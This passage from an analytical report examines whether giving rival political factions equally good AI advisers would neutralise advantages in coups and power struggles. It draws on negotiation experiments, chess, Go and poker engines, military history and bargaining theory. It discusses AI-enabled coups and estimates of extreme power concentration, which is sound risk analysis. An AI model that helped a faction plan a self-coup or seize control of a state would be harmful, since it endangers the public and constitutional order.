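Some experiments found that better models or better information did not help. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared four models with human negotiators and found no improvement from better models, which tended to bargain towards fixed points whatever their leverage. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), telling only the seller about the other side's preferences helped the buyer, because the seller made concessions without getting enough in return. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) found that an agent that had learned only from one-to-one negotiations made far fewer deals when rival agents competed for the same customers. An adviser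 that does well against one opponent may therefore do badly in a struggle among three or more factions.

### A new move in Rock-Paper-Scissors

A better adviser might also discover an option that nobody else has. *Rock, Paper, Scissors, ... Dynamite* (Lohn, 2026) studies what such an option is worth by adding a fourth move to the children's game. If Dynamite beats everything else, a player who alone has it wins every round. If both players have it, both always play it and every round is a draw, so neither does better on average than in the original game.

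Dynamite is worth much less if a single ordinary move beats it. Suppose it beats Rock and Paper but loses to Scissors. The holder no longer needs Paper, because Dynamite does at least as well against every move the rival has.

| Holder's move | Against Scissors | Against Rock | Against Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scissors | Draw | Loss | Win |
| Rock | Win | Draw | Loss |
| Dynamite | Loss | Win | Win |

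If the rival kept playing Rock, Paper and Scissors equally often, the holder could play Dynamite every round and win two out of three. A rival who knows about Dynamite will play Scissors more often. In equilibrium, the rival plays Rock 2/9 of the time, Paper 3/9 and Scissors 4/9, while the holder plays Rock 4/9 of the time, Scissors 2/9 and Dynamite 3/9.

The rival cannot do better by changing this mixture, because all three of its moves have the same net loss of 1/9. Scissors loses to Rock 4/9 of the time and beats Dynamite 3/9 of the time. Rock loses to Dynamite 3/9 of the time and beats Scissors 2/9 of the time. Paper loses to Scissors or Dynamite 5/9 of the time and beats Rock 4/9 of the time. On average, the holder's wins therefore exceed its losses by one in every nine rounds. With draws counted as half a win, its success rate is 5/9, or 55.6 per cent, up from 50 per cent.

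Much of this gain comes from the threat of Dynamite, which pushes the rival towards Scissors, and Scissors loses to Rock. On average, the holder wins 16 of every 81 rounds with Rock, 15 with Dynamite and 6 with Scissors. If both players get Dynamite, it replaces Paper for each of them, and the game is ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors again.

The advantage shrinks further in larger games where more of the rival's replies draw with or beat the new move. In one seven-move game, Dynamite beats three moves, draws with three and loses to one, and a side that alone has it gains only one extra win in 35 rounds. Lohn then gives the rival a weaker Dynamite that beats only two moves. Depending on which two, the original holder's advantage either falls to one win in 45 rounds or becomes a disadvantage of one in 56. The weaker version can give the rival the advantage because the moves it beats matter more.

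These advantages stay small only if the rival knows the new move exists and has time to adjust. A player with a secret Dynamite could win two rounds in three until the rival noticed. Plotters usually keep their plans secret, and if their first attempt succeeds, the defenders may never get a chance to adjust.

### Disputes with rules and struggles without them

In New Jersey, both sides helped choose the arbitrator and could veto one they thought biased. The arbitrator had to pick one of the two offers, so neither side could do worse than the other's proposal. A town that lost could try again when the next contract came up. But in a self-coup, an early victory can change who decides the later disputes, and the loser may also lose the money, office or freedom it needs to compete again.

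Arbitration also gave a side without a lawyer time to hire one. A case usually took several months and often more than a year, and each side could see at the hearings whether the other had a lawyer. Employers who were slow to hire one lost some wage disputes, but a legislature that got its adviser a year after the president did might not survive long enough to benefit from it.

The negotiation experiments leave out force. In Liang and Xu's experiment, both sides got nothing if they failed to agree, and neither could take what it wanted. If a president and a general fail to agree, the general may use troops, and both know this while bargaining. Structural resources would probably affect such a bargain even more than patience affected the bargains in the experiments.

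Elections, court challenges and coalition talks resemble the measured cases most closely. In these lawful contests, equal advice would probably remove most of what either side would gain from being the only one with an adviser. A military coup is different because, on Singh's account, soldiers follow whoever they expect other soldiers to follow. A small lead in persuasion could so win over most of the army, while a similar lead in an election would move only a few votes.

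## What happened in chess, Go and poker once everyone had superhuman engines?

Players of chess, Go and poker have had expert software for years, and almost anyone can get it. A free program on an ordinary laptop plays chess far better than the world champion. Players have therefore had time to adjust to opponents who have the same software, and no political faction has yet been in that situation.

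The effects of engines depend on whether players may consult them during a game or only while preparing. A president who asks an adviser before every decision is like a player who uses an engine during the game, while a colonel who rehearses a plan with an adviser but must carry it out alone is like a player who only trains with one.

### Chess with the engine running

In correspondence chess, the rules allow engines and players have days to think about each move. The 32nd world championship final ran from June 2020 to October 2022, with 50 days for every ten moves. According to *32nd ICCF WC statistics*, 119 of the final's 136 games were drawn. One player lost 13 of the other 17, and without his games there were 116 draws in 120, or about 97 per cent. The American Jon Edwards won the title on tie-break, with two wins and 14 draws.

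Draws became more common as engines improved. Records kept by CCLA, an American correspondence league, show that 75 per cent of games were drawn in the 25th final, 82 per cent in the 26th and 93 per cent in the 30th. In the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (2023), one poster counted 55 draws so far in the next final, and another thought the only win might come from a player miscopying the engine's move.

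Before strong engines, the best players could win by a wide margin. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards recalls that Hans Berliner won the fifth championship with twelve more wins than losses, three points ahead of the field. Edwards does not think better computers explain his own title. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess*, Edwards (2023) argues that engines are weak at long-term planning in fixed structures, and that he thought of the key ideas himself and used the computer to check them. He may be right, but at that level his insight produced only two wins in 16 games.

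*Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (2026) puts the draw rate at about 95 per cent for top engines playing each other, compared with 65 to 75 per cent for elite humans. Organisers of engine tournaments therefore start the games from openings that favour one side. Chess for All Ages (2021), a chess blog, quotes the reasoning behind one set of these openings: "Providing imbalanced opening lines is essential to differentiating engine playing strength".

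The final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, or TCEC, uses 50 openings, and each engine plays both sides of each one. If an opening is too even, both games are drawn, and if it is too lopsided, the favoured side wins both, so in either case the engines score a point each. An opening separates them only if one engine can win with the better side and draw with the worse one, or win both games. Selectors therefore look for positions near the boundary between a draw and a win, and in some of its lower leagues TCEC aims to keep draws below 80 per cent. Chessdom's *TCEC 28 Superfinal openings book* (2025) describes a search for the August 2025 final through hundreds of lines, including some from a collection called Unbalanced Human Openings.

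With openings like these, 50 of the 100 games in the 2023 final were decisive. The blog My TCEC Experience (2023) reports that Stockfish, the leading free engine, beat Leela by 27 wins to 23. Correspondence players have begun to copy the method. *ICCF tries to value draws*, a forum thread started by Uski, mentions an experimental tournament with similar openings.

Neither of the standard contest functions describes this pattern well, because both make a slightly larger lead slightly more valuable. In chess between near-perfect players, a small lead is worth almost nothing until it becomes large enough to force a win, so White's advantage of moving first rarely matters. Political factions seldom start level, and nobody adjusts their starting positions to keep the contest close. The high draw rate in correspondence chess is therefore a poor guide to a struggle in which one side already has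 most of the army.

### Chess with the engine only in training

Most chess players aren't allowed to use an engine during a game, but they prepare with one. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (Ben-Moshe and Genesove, 2026) studied 3.9 million slow tournament games played from March 2015 to November 2023. Stockfish 12, released in September 2020, was the first version of that engine to judge positions with a neural network, and it was about 130 rating points stronger than the previous version.

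Draws rose from about 24 per cent of games before the pandemic to about 28 per cent after it. They also rose by about four percentage points among pairs of players who had met in both periods with the same colours, so a change in who was playing does not explain the increase. The median rating fell only slightly, from 1951 to 1928.

The rating formula explains how both can be true. Chess uses the Elo system, which predicts a player's score, counting a draw as half a win, from the gap between the two ratings:

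expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

The Elo formula is the difference form of the contest function, with ratings in place of effort and k equal to about 0.0058. If all players improve by the same number of points, their expected scores against each other stay the same, so their ratings don't change. The improvement shows up in the draw rate instead, because stronger players draw more often.

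Ben-Moshe and Genesove used this to estimate how much players had improved. Players rated 2000 after the pandemic had the same pattern of results as players rated 2144 before it, and players rated 1700 matched those previously rated 1906. The weaker players therefore seem to have gained more, and the 300-point gap between the two groups is now equivalent to only about 238 pre-pandemic points.

That narrowing helped underdogs, mostly by turning losses into draws. In games between players whose ratings averaged 2000 and differed by 200 points, the favourite's chance of winning fell by 5.2 percentage points. The chance of a draw rose by 4.7 points, and the underdog's chance of winning by only 0.5. Overall, the favourite's expected score fell from about 70 per cent to 67, but it hardly changed among pairs who had met in both periods.

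The order of players barely changed either. Ben-Moshe and Genesove compared players' movement in the rankings over three years before the pandemic with their movement over a period spanning it. Within each fifth of the rankings, the predicted later position differed by no more than 0.2 percentile points between the two periods. If only some players had benefited from the new engine, they would have pulled away from the others.

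The study doesn't record who used an engine, and the new version came out during the pandemic, which changed players' habits in other ways. It also can't show what happened when players first got superhuman advice, because engines had already been beating the best humans for years when the new version came out. Ben-Moshe and Genesove suggest that the new version mattered partly because players stopped doubting it, whereas they had sometimes distrusted earlier engines' judgement of slow, strategic positions. Generals might be just as slow to trust a new adviser.

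Most of those players were rated below 2300, well short of the elite. Draws were already common at the top. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) notes that 75 per cent of the games in the 1886 world championship match had a winner, compared with under 25 per cent of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five title matches. Engines can explain only part of this decline in decisive games, since players had been making fewer mistakes for generations before engines became strong.

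After nine games of the current title match, the challenger, Javokhir Sindarov, leads Gukesh Dommaraju by two points, with two wins and seven draws (ChessBase, *World Championship Game 9*, 2026). Sindarov won the sixth game with a risky opening chosen for surprise. He gave up a rook for a less valuable piece on move 13, which put Gukesh's king and clock under pressure until Gukesh blundered on move 23 (Lichess, *WCC 2026 Round 6*, 2026). Such a choice makes sense only against someone who has to think without the engine. Incentives also matter. *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* links a lower draw rate among strong players in a recent month partly to the 2026 Candidates Tournament, where a win was worth much more than a draw.

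### Grandmasters with an extra piece

Odds matches measure, in units of material, how much superhuman skill is worth to a side that alone has it. Leela Chess Zero, a free neural-network engine, starts without one of its pieces and plays a grandmaster who has a full set and no engine. The scores below count a draw as half a point.

| Date | Grandmaster | Leela's handicap | Grandmaster's time | Score, Leela first |
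|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | Knight | Fast games, six of ten at 3 min + 2 sec a move | 3–7 |
| Autumn 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | Knight | 15 min + 10 sec a move | 15–3 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | Knight | Fast games, ten of 14 at 3 min + 2 sec a move | 9.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Knight | 60 min + 30 sec a move | 3.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | Knight | 3 min + 2 sec a move | 8.5–0.5 |
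| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | 3 min + 2 sec a move | 14–2 |
| 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3 min + 2 sec a move | 9.5–4.5 |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Queen, in return for a knight | 3 min + 1 sec a move | 14–20 |

*Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) gives Leela's scores against Navara and Liang, who had almost identical ratings. Between the two matches, the developers replaced a general-purpose network with one trained for odds games, and Leela improved because the new network had learned to beat people. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) explains that this network was trained on knight-odds games against an engine that imitated strong human play, and reports the score against Lenderman.

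The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the bots, reported most of the later scores. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) quotes him on Benjamin and on Caruana, then ranked second in the world. The two Nakamura results come from Kaufman's *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025) and *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. Several of the matches were casual online sessions, and Nakamura kept talking while he played, so the exact scores deserve less weight than their direction.

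Xiong was the only player to come out ahead over 30 games in an open challenge that offered $300 to the first titled player to do so, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). He had a losing record on his first day. He said that earlier practice against the bot that plays without a queen had helped.

An engine's advantage over a human shrinks when the human has more time to think. Benjamin, a former US champion rated below Caruana and Nakamura, narrowly won his match with an hour for each game, while Leela moved in a second or two. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a stricter test, with cash prizes, players in one room and 90 minutes each. Playing without a rook against opponents rated between 1900 and 2463, Leela won 18 games, drew eight and lost five. The players who beat it simplified the position and had accuracy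 scores of at least 97 per cent in the games they won. From these games, Kaufman estimates that in slow chess Leela would be evenly matched against an opponent rated about 2600 when playing without a knight, and about 2400 when playing without a rook.

Leela's advantage depends on its opponent making mistakes, so searching for longer can make it play worse. In the discussion of the Benjamin match, Kaufman explains that with a deeper search, the engine evaluates every move as losing. It then picks the move that would last longest against a perfect opponent, instead of setting problems that a human might get wrong. *Search-contempt* (2025) puts the limit on useful search at about 800 positions per move when Leela plays without a queen, 10,000 without a rook and 20,000 without a knight. Its modified search method weakened this effect and added about 150 rating points against humans online.

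The same handicap matters much more against other engines. In 700 games discussed in *Komodo-Dragon-2 vs Stockfish 14 at knight odss* (Kaufman, 2021), a top engine gave a knight to much weaker engines and scored 55.6 per cent. In the handicap games posted in *Stockfish Handicap Matches*, Stockfish 11 scored about 85 per cent against the old engine Fruit, but only 12.5 per cent against the much stronger rofChade. The missing material decides more games as the opponent's skill approaches that of the side giving the handicap, and between equal engines the side without the knight would almost always lose.

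An exclusive adviser might therefore let a faction with fewer structural resources beat a stronger one, especially if the stronger one has to decide quickly. Once the stronger faction has an equally good adviser, it can keep the situation simple until its extra resources count, as the winners in Jerusalem did.

### Go after AlphaGo

AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and strong programs soon became available for training. Professionals could not use them during games, so Go is another case in which players had advice only while preparing. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) used a superhuman program to judge moves from before and after AlphaGo. It measured the gap in quality between the human's move and the program's, and found that players had adapted to AI. A program at human level would not have worked as the judge,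 because it would fail to recognise a move better than its own.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) found that after superhuman Go programs appeared, human players made sharply better decisions and played more moves that nobody had tried before. The improvement was still sharp when Shin and colleagues removed every move that matched the program's first choice, which suggests that players had learned some of the reasoning behind the program's choices and not just memorised them. It is still unclear whether trying new moves caused the better play.

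The gains were uneven. Choi and colleagues' *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* compared professionals' moves before and after the release of an AI training program. It found that younger players improved more, and that the marginal benefit was larger for less skilled players than for the strongest. Weaker players also seem to have gained more in the chess ratings. The age difference suggests that a faction whose leaders are slow to take up new tools could fall behind even when everyone has access to them. Even superhuman programs are not flawless, and researchers have built attacks that beat them at Go.

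Win rates in Go could not have shown any of this. As Ben-Moshe and Genesove point out, Go games almost never end in draws, so one player almost always wins, and if both players improve, the results need not change. Election results would be just as uninformative if two parties both became much better at campaigning.

### What poker solvers guarantee

Poker players cannot see each other's cards, so a good strategy has to include unpredictable bluffing. A *solver* is a program that calculates how often to bluff. A common type starts with crude strategies for both players, plays them against each other many times, and after each pass shifts each strategy toward the actions that would have done better. In a two-player game, the average of all these strategies approaches an equilibrium. The solver then gives the probabilities of folding, calling or raising with each hand in each situation.

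Suppose the pot holds $100, and Alice can bet another $100 or give up the pot. She is equally likely to have an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, and Bob's hand beats only the worthless one. In equilibrium, Alice always bets her strong hand and bluffs with half of her worthless ones, while Bob calls half of her bets.

If Bob instead calls every bet, Alice wins $200 with a strong hand and loses $100 when she bluffs, which averages $75 over all her hands. If he folds to every bet, she wins $100 on the three-quarters of hands that she bets, which also averages $75. She will average at least $75 however he mixes calling and folding.

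The same protection exists in every two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. If Alice plays an equilibrium strategy, no reply earns Bob more than his equilibrium result, so no reply can make Alice do worse than hers. Over a long poker match the players also take turns in each seat, so the value of the game is zero. A player who follows an equilibrium strategy therefore cannot lose on average, apart from the house's fee.

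This safety costs some profit against weak opponents. If Alice knew that Bob always called, she could stop bluffing and make $100 a hand on average instead of $75. Strong players therefore learn the equilibrium from a solver and depart from it when they spot an opponent's mistake, though a rival who notices can then exploit them.

The guarantee fails with three players. In one example, Alice, Bob and Carol each choose heads or tails. A player who differs from the other two collects $1 from each. If all three match, nobody pays. Choosing at random is an equilibrium in which each player breaks even on average.

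Now suppose that Bob always chooses heads and Carol always chooses tails. Alice must match one of them, so the other is the odd one out and she loses $1 every round. Choosing at random doesn't protect her, and neither does any other strategy. If she keeps choosing at random, Bob and Carol each gain 50 cents a round on average, and neither can do better by changing alone. This is a second equilibrium of the same game, and Bob and Carol can reach it without a secret agreement if they settle into different habits.

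Poker programs have beaten strong humans with and without the guarantee. Libratus defeated four leading professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em in 2017. Pluribus beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019, although no theorem guaranteed that it would.

There is less evidence on profits. Professionals often say that solvers have shrunk their margins, but players' winnings are mostly private, and the mix of strong and weak opponents changes from year to year. The house's fee makes a decline plausible. If the house takes $5 from every $100 pot, two equally good players each lose $2.50 per pot on average, however good they are. Professionals earn a living only by being better than their opponents, so if solvers raised everyone to the same level, they would all lose money.

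### How far politics resembles these games

Players of all three games accept fixed rules. A chess player who is ahead in a match cannot change how a rook moves or replace the arbiter, but a president who is winning a self-coup can replace the judges. Engines become skilled by playing enormous numbers of games under the same rules, and no adviser can practise for a constitutional crisis that way.

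Chess and Go players also see the whole board. Poker players can't see each other's cards, but they know which cards are in the deck. In a power struggle, the defenders may not know who is plotting against them, how many plotters there are, or whether there is a plot at all. Even with equally good advisers, the sides would still have different information.

Tournament rules forbid players to help each other, but much of politics is forming alliances. If a president, a general and a legislature all had superhuman advisers, any two of them could still combine against the third, as Bob and Carol do. The third faction's adviser would have to find it an ally, because playing well alone would not be enough.

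Draws may matter most. Among evenly matched chess players rated 2000, draws rose from about 30 to 35 per cent, so each side's chance of winning fell from about 35 to 32.5 per cent. If plotters need an outright win and a draw leaves the constitution in place, equal improvement of this kind helps the defenders. If both sides could use engines during play, as in the 32nd correspondence final, the plotters' chance would be below 2 per cent, excluding the one player who lost 13 games. But a draw protects no one if it leaves two rival presidents each holding half the army. A struggle over a single office may therefore be more like Go, where one side has to win and a shared improvement can leave the odds unchanged.

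## If every side plans almost perfectly, do resources decide the outcome?

When two equal chess engines play and one starts without a knight, that side almost always loses. By analogy, among equally well-advised factions, the one with the most troops, money or authority should almost always win. The argument for this has four steps:

1. In a two-sided contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, perfect play on both sides produces the value of the game.
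2. That value depends only on the rules and the starting position.
3. Superhuman advisers bring both sides close to perfect play, so results come close to the value.
4. In politics the starting position consists of structural resources, so these decide who wins.

Suppose one faction has resources of 6 and its rival has 4, a skilled planner doubles what either can do, and the larger total always wins. If each faction independently has an even chance of finding a skilled planner, the weaker one wins a quarter of the time, when it alone finds one and leads by 8 to 6. If both have skilled planners, the totals are 12 and 8 and the stronger faction always wins. It would also always win if neither had one, so in this example resources decide the outcome whenever the factions are equally skilled, however well they plan. Near-perfect planning matters because it leaves little room for one side to plan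 better than the other.

### Problems with the argument

The value of a game is often only a probability of winning. In the two-buildings example, resources set the odds, but the result of each attempt still depended on luck. Thicker walls at south cut the plotters' chance of success to one in three. A country may face only one serious coup attempt in a generation, and the weaker side could win it.

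A side gets these odds only if its rival can't predict its choices, which may be difficult when both consult copies of the same model. Artificial Wasteland's *The Same Dice* (2026) describes an experiment in which forty copies of one Claude model each had to name a number from 1 to 100, and all of them chose 37. When the instructions asked for a number that few other copies would choose, many based their choice on a session identifier. Every copy had the same identifier, and 18 of the forty arrived at 60. With a private token or access to a computer's command line, the copies spread out about as well as real dice would. Such a source of randomness is easy to provide, but without it, a general's adviser and the president's adviser might pick the same day when each tries to choose one at random.

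The second step assumes that the game has a single value, but a military coup, as Singh describes it, has several equilibria and no single value. Suppose an officer gains 10 if he backs the eventual winner and nothing if he backs the loser, and that loyalty to the constitution is worth another 2 to him if he backs the president. He does better backing the general if he thinks the general has more than a 60 per cent chance of winning. If every officer reasons this way, the general wins if they all expect him to win and loses if they all expect him to lose, even though the troops, weapons and money are the same in both cases. The officers would stay with the president whatever they expected only if loyalty were worth at least 10 to them.

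Loyalty and legitimacy, meaning people's acceptance that a ruler has the right to rule, are also resources that advice can change. In the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI changed people's attitudes more than champion debaters did. A faction with a persuasive adviser might start with few supporters and end with many, although a rival with an equally good adviser would be trying to win over the same people. The fourth step could still hold if we counted every belief and loyalty as part of the starting position, but then the claim that resources decide the outcome would predict very little, because nobody could measure those resources beforehand.

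Superhuman advice may also be far from perfect. The best forecasting bots are now about level with teams of professionals, and neither can foresee most political crises in detail. One adviser may therefore still be much better than another, even if both use the same model. James Tillman's essay *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026), in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter, argues that some recent models keep improving when they use far more computing power on a task than they used on almost any task in training. A faction that could afford a hundred times as much computing power per question might then get better advice than its rivals from the same model. Skill would still matter, but resources would decide the outcome because factions could buy skill.

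This effect may be weaker in politics than elsewhere. Tillman expects the gains to extend furthest in fields such as mathematics and hacking, where a model can easily recognise partial progress. Partial progress is much harder to recognise in a plan to win over a legislature.

### What battles show about skill and numbers

Military history offers a rough test, because armies have differed widely in both skill and equipment. Stephen Biddle, whose work Hwang cites, calls an army's doctrine and tactics its force employment. According to a review of his book *Military Power* (2005), force employment matters as much as the size of the forces and the sophistication of their technology.

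In Biddle's explanation, firepower was so lethal by 1914 that troops who crossed open ground in a mass were likely to die. The armies that coped best learned to use cover, spread out, suppress the enemy's fire, move in small independent units and hold reserves in depth. Biddle calls this combination the modern system. An army that hasn't mastered it loses soldiers too quickly to benefit from having more of them.

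Ashbrook's *Transformation*, another review, recounts that Biddle tested the theory on three battles that seemed to favour explanations based on numbers or technology. These were the German breakthrough on the Somme in 1918, the failed British attempt to break out of Normandy in Operation Goodwood in 1944, and the American-led victory over Iraq in 1991. Force employment explained all three better than numbers or technology did, and it also did better in statistical data and computer simulations.

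This is weak evidence against the perfect-play argument because it mostly shows what happens when skill is unequal. The Iraqi army of 1991 was well equipped but badly handled. On Biddle's account, superior numbers can be decisive or almost irrelevant, depending on how both sides use their forces. If two armies are both skilled enough to survive each other's fire, the larger one can turn its numbers into an advantage, as the perfect-play argument predicts.

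The history gives more reason to doubt that equal access to good advice produces equal skill. The methods of the modern system have been known since 1918, yet many armies have never mastered them, partly because they require difficult political and social choices. For example, small independent units need junior officers who can act on their own, and a ruler who fears a coup may not want such officers. Skill in battle may also depend on wealth. Across several hundred battles from 1898 to 1987, armies from richer economies regularly outperformed those from poorer ones.

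### Why well-advised rivals might make a deal

The perfect-play argument treats a power struggle as a game in which one side gains exactly what the other loses, but fighting destroys things that both sides value. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational leaders ever fight when a deal could give them the same result without the damage. His article is about states, but much of the reasoning applies to factions.

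Suppose two sides are dividing $100. Either can start a fight that costs each side $20 and gives the winner everything. If each side is equally likely to win, fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, if the first side wins with probability p and fighting costs the first and second sides a and b, as shares of the prize, both prefer any deal that gives the first side a share between p − a and p + b. The table shows other cases with the same prize and costs.

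| What the sides believe about a fight | First side needs | Second side needs | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both think the chances are even | $30 | $30 | Yes |
| Both think the first side has an 80% chance | $60 | $0 | Yes |
| Each is certain that it would win | $80 | $80 | No |
| Whoever attacks first has a 75% chance | $55 | $55 | No |

Good advisers should make mutual overconfidence rarer. Fearon gives three reasons why two sides might disagree about who would win: emotion clouds their judgement, the problem is too complex for them to analyse, or each knows something that the other doesn't. Superhuman advice would help directly with emotion and complexity. Fearon also cites the game theorist John Harsanyi's argument that rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate. If their advisers agreed on the odds, the president and the general would have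 less reason to fight.

Their settlement would then follow the balance of power. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong essay, predicts that rational states will divide what is in dispute roughly in proportion to their military strength. In the table, raising the first side's chance of winning from 50 to 80 per cent moves the share both sides would accept for it from $30–70 to $60–100. Resources set this range, but it is still $40 wide, and bargaining decides where in it the sides settle. In the AI negotiations run by Liang and Xu, patience had a large effect on where the sides settled.

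Fewer fights would not necessarily make a constitution safer. In one of Fearon's models, one side makes a demand and the other can only accept it or fight. If both know all the facts, the first side demands as much as the second will give up to avoid a fight. With the costs of fighting used here, a president with an 80 per cent chance of winning could demand the whole $100, and the legislature would do no better by resisting. If the prize were control of the state, the legislature would be agreeing to a self-coup.

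### Secrets and promises that survive good advice

An adviser cannot analyse facts that the other side has hidden. Before their war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at 50 per cent if it attacked immediately. Fearon attributes much of this disagreement to what only the Japanese knew. They had far better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and they knew how much their own army had improved. If Japan had simply announced this, the Russians would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining the plan of attack might have ruined the plan.

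Plotters have the same difficulty. A general could prove his strength to the president by naming the regiments that would follow him, but the president could then arrest their commanders. If he only says he has the army behind him, the president learns little, because a general without the army would say the same thing. Risky actions, such as moving troops towards the capital, are more convincing, but they can start the fight that both sides want to avoid. A superhuman adviser might see through some bluffs, but it would also help its own client bluff.

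Factions can also fight when they agree on who would win. A president may know the general's strength exactly but not how much the general would sacrifice to keep his post. In Fearon's model, the president's best demand then usually carries some risk of a fight, provided that fighting would not harm the president too much. A smaller demand would be safer but would gain him less.

Some deals fail even when neither side has secrets, because one side cannot trust the other to keep its promise. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise not to shoot. In the last row of the table, each side needs at least $55 to give up the advantage of attacking first, and there is only $100 to share. With these costs, no split is safe once the first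 attacker's chance of winning exceeds 70 per cent. Within a country, courts and police can usually enforce promises, but not reliably in a struggle over who controls them.

A shift in power can have the same effect. Suppose that the general's chance of winning a fight is p₁ this year and will be p₂ from next year on. Whoever wins a fight keeps control permanently. The president values each year's control at δ times the year before, and a fight would cost him c, measured in years of full control. Fearon shows that the president does better to attack now if

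δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

With δ at 0.9, a rise in the general's chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent is enough to make the president fight now, provided the fight harms him less than losing four years' control would. He fights even if the general offers him everything he wants this year, because the general cannot promise to remain as generous once he is stronger. In this model, the president fears the peace terms he would later have to accept rather than an attack. The LessWrong essay considers such commitment problems the larger danger between states as one of them approaches superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

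Better advice doesn't remove the incentive to break a promise, which exists in these models even though both sides already understand everything. But an adviser might find a deal that removes that incentive. Fearon notes that a side growing stronger can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away part of the source of its new strength. For example, a general might put part of his automated forces under the legislature's command.

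A single office is hard to share, which seems to be another obstacle to a deal. Fearon's example is the dispute over the Spanish throne before the Franco-Prussian War, though the two candidates could in principle have taken turns. Powell (2006) argues that bargaining over something indivisible is really a problem of commitment. Two factions could draw lots for the presidency or alternate every two years, but whoever went first might refuse to leave.

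### Which resources would count most?

Political office, control of armed forces, and computing power would probably matter most. Holding office gives a leader legal authority over the state's staff, and perhaps over AI systems that replace them. Armed forces are less reliable today, because soldiers can refuse orders. Rose Hadshar, a co-author of Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, told 80,000 Hours that launching a coup currently requires many people to cooperate, and that she expects AI to remove this limit. Public support would then be worth less, since people could no longer stop a plot by withholding their labour.

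Computing power would become more valuable for the same reason. Hadshar points out that money is hard to turn into human labour, because people have particular skills, refuse some tasks and are difficult to organise in very large numbers. A rich faction with enough computing power could instead run more copies of an AI system. Rivals with equal access to the model would then still have AI workforces of very different sizes.

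The companies that build the systems might turn this into political power. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) notes that the leading AI companies have stayed within a few months of each other. If automated research let one of them pull far ahead, the police and the army might come to depend on that company alone. One remedy that interests her is a rule that any model a company uses internally must also be on sale to everyone, which would give rivals more equal access.

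Estimates from November 2026 give governments the stronger position. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous post linked from Forethought's newsletter, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent. This assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what the people controlling it intend. Most of the risk involves a head of government. Routes involving only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8 per cent, mainly because the company's government could see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

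These numbers are mostly personal judgement, since nonplus gives wide ranges and combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. The total also covers cases in which rivals' advice isn't equally good, so it can't show how much resources would matter when it is. The reasoning about companies is more useful because it depends on a government's power to intervene, not on who has the better adviser. Government intervention is less of an obstacle if the company and the government work together. One of the two largest routes in the post is an alliance between a democratic head of government and a leading AI company, which would combine political office and armed force with computing power. The other is an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI.

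## Does equal advice take away the underdog's cleverness?

Weak sides sometimes beat much stronger ones, and people usually credit the winner's cleverness. If they are right, equal advice should make such upsets rarer, because the stronger side's adviser could anticipate the clever plan and prepare for it.

### Wars between very unequal sides

In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) examined 197 wars from 1800 to 1998. He measured each side's strength by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He halved the stronger side's figure, because great powers usually have commitments elsewhere, and kept only wars in which the ratio was still at least 5 to 1. The ratio for the United States against North Vietnam was 49 to 1. The weaker side won nearly 30 per cent of the time.

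He then divided strategies into direct ones, meant to destroy the enemy's capacity to fight, usually by attacking its army, and indirect ones, meant to destroy its will to fight. The weaker side's indirect strategy is guerrilla war, in which small forces avoid pitched battles and inflict losses over time. The stronger side's is what Arreguín-Toft calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, mostly by harming civilians.

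His theory is that the stronger side wins when both sides use the same approach, because it can use its full strength. When the approaches differ, the weaker side can avoid that strength, and the war drags on until the stronger side's public or elite gives up. His appendix lists the strategies and outcomes for 169 of the wars.

| Approaches | Wars | Stronger side won | Stronger side did not win |
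|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 147 | 112 (76.2%) | 35 (23.8%) |
| Opposite | 22 | 8 (36.4%) | 14 (63.6%) |
| All | 169 | 120 (71.0%) | 49 (29.0%) |

The last column includes stalemates and unfinished wars. Opposite-approach wars lasted 4.86 years on average, and same-approach wars 2.69.

A strong side would lose less often if it always matched its opponent's approach, and a good adviser might help it do that. But the gain would be small. If strong sides had won 76.2 per cent of the 22 opposite-approach wars, they would have won about 17 instead of 8, and their overall failure rate would have fallen from 29 per cent to 24. Most of the underdogs' successes came in wars where the approaches matched, so this kind of cleverness cannot explain them.

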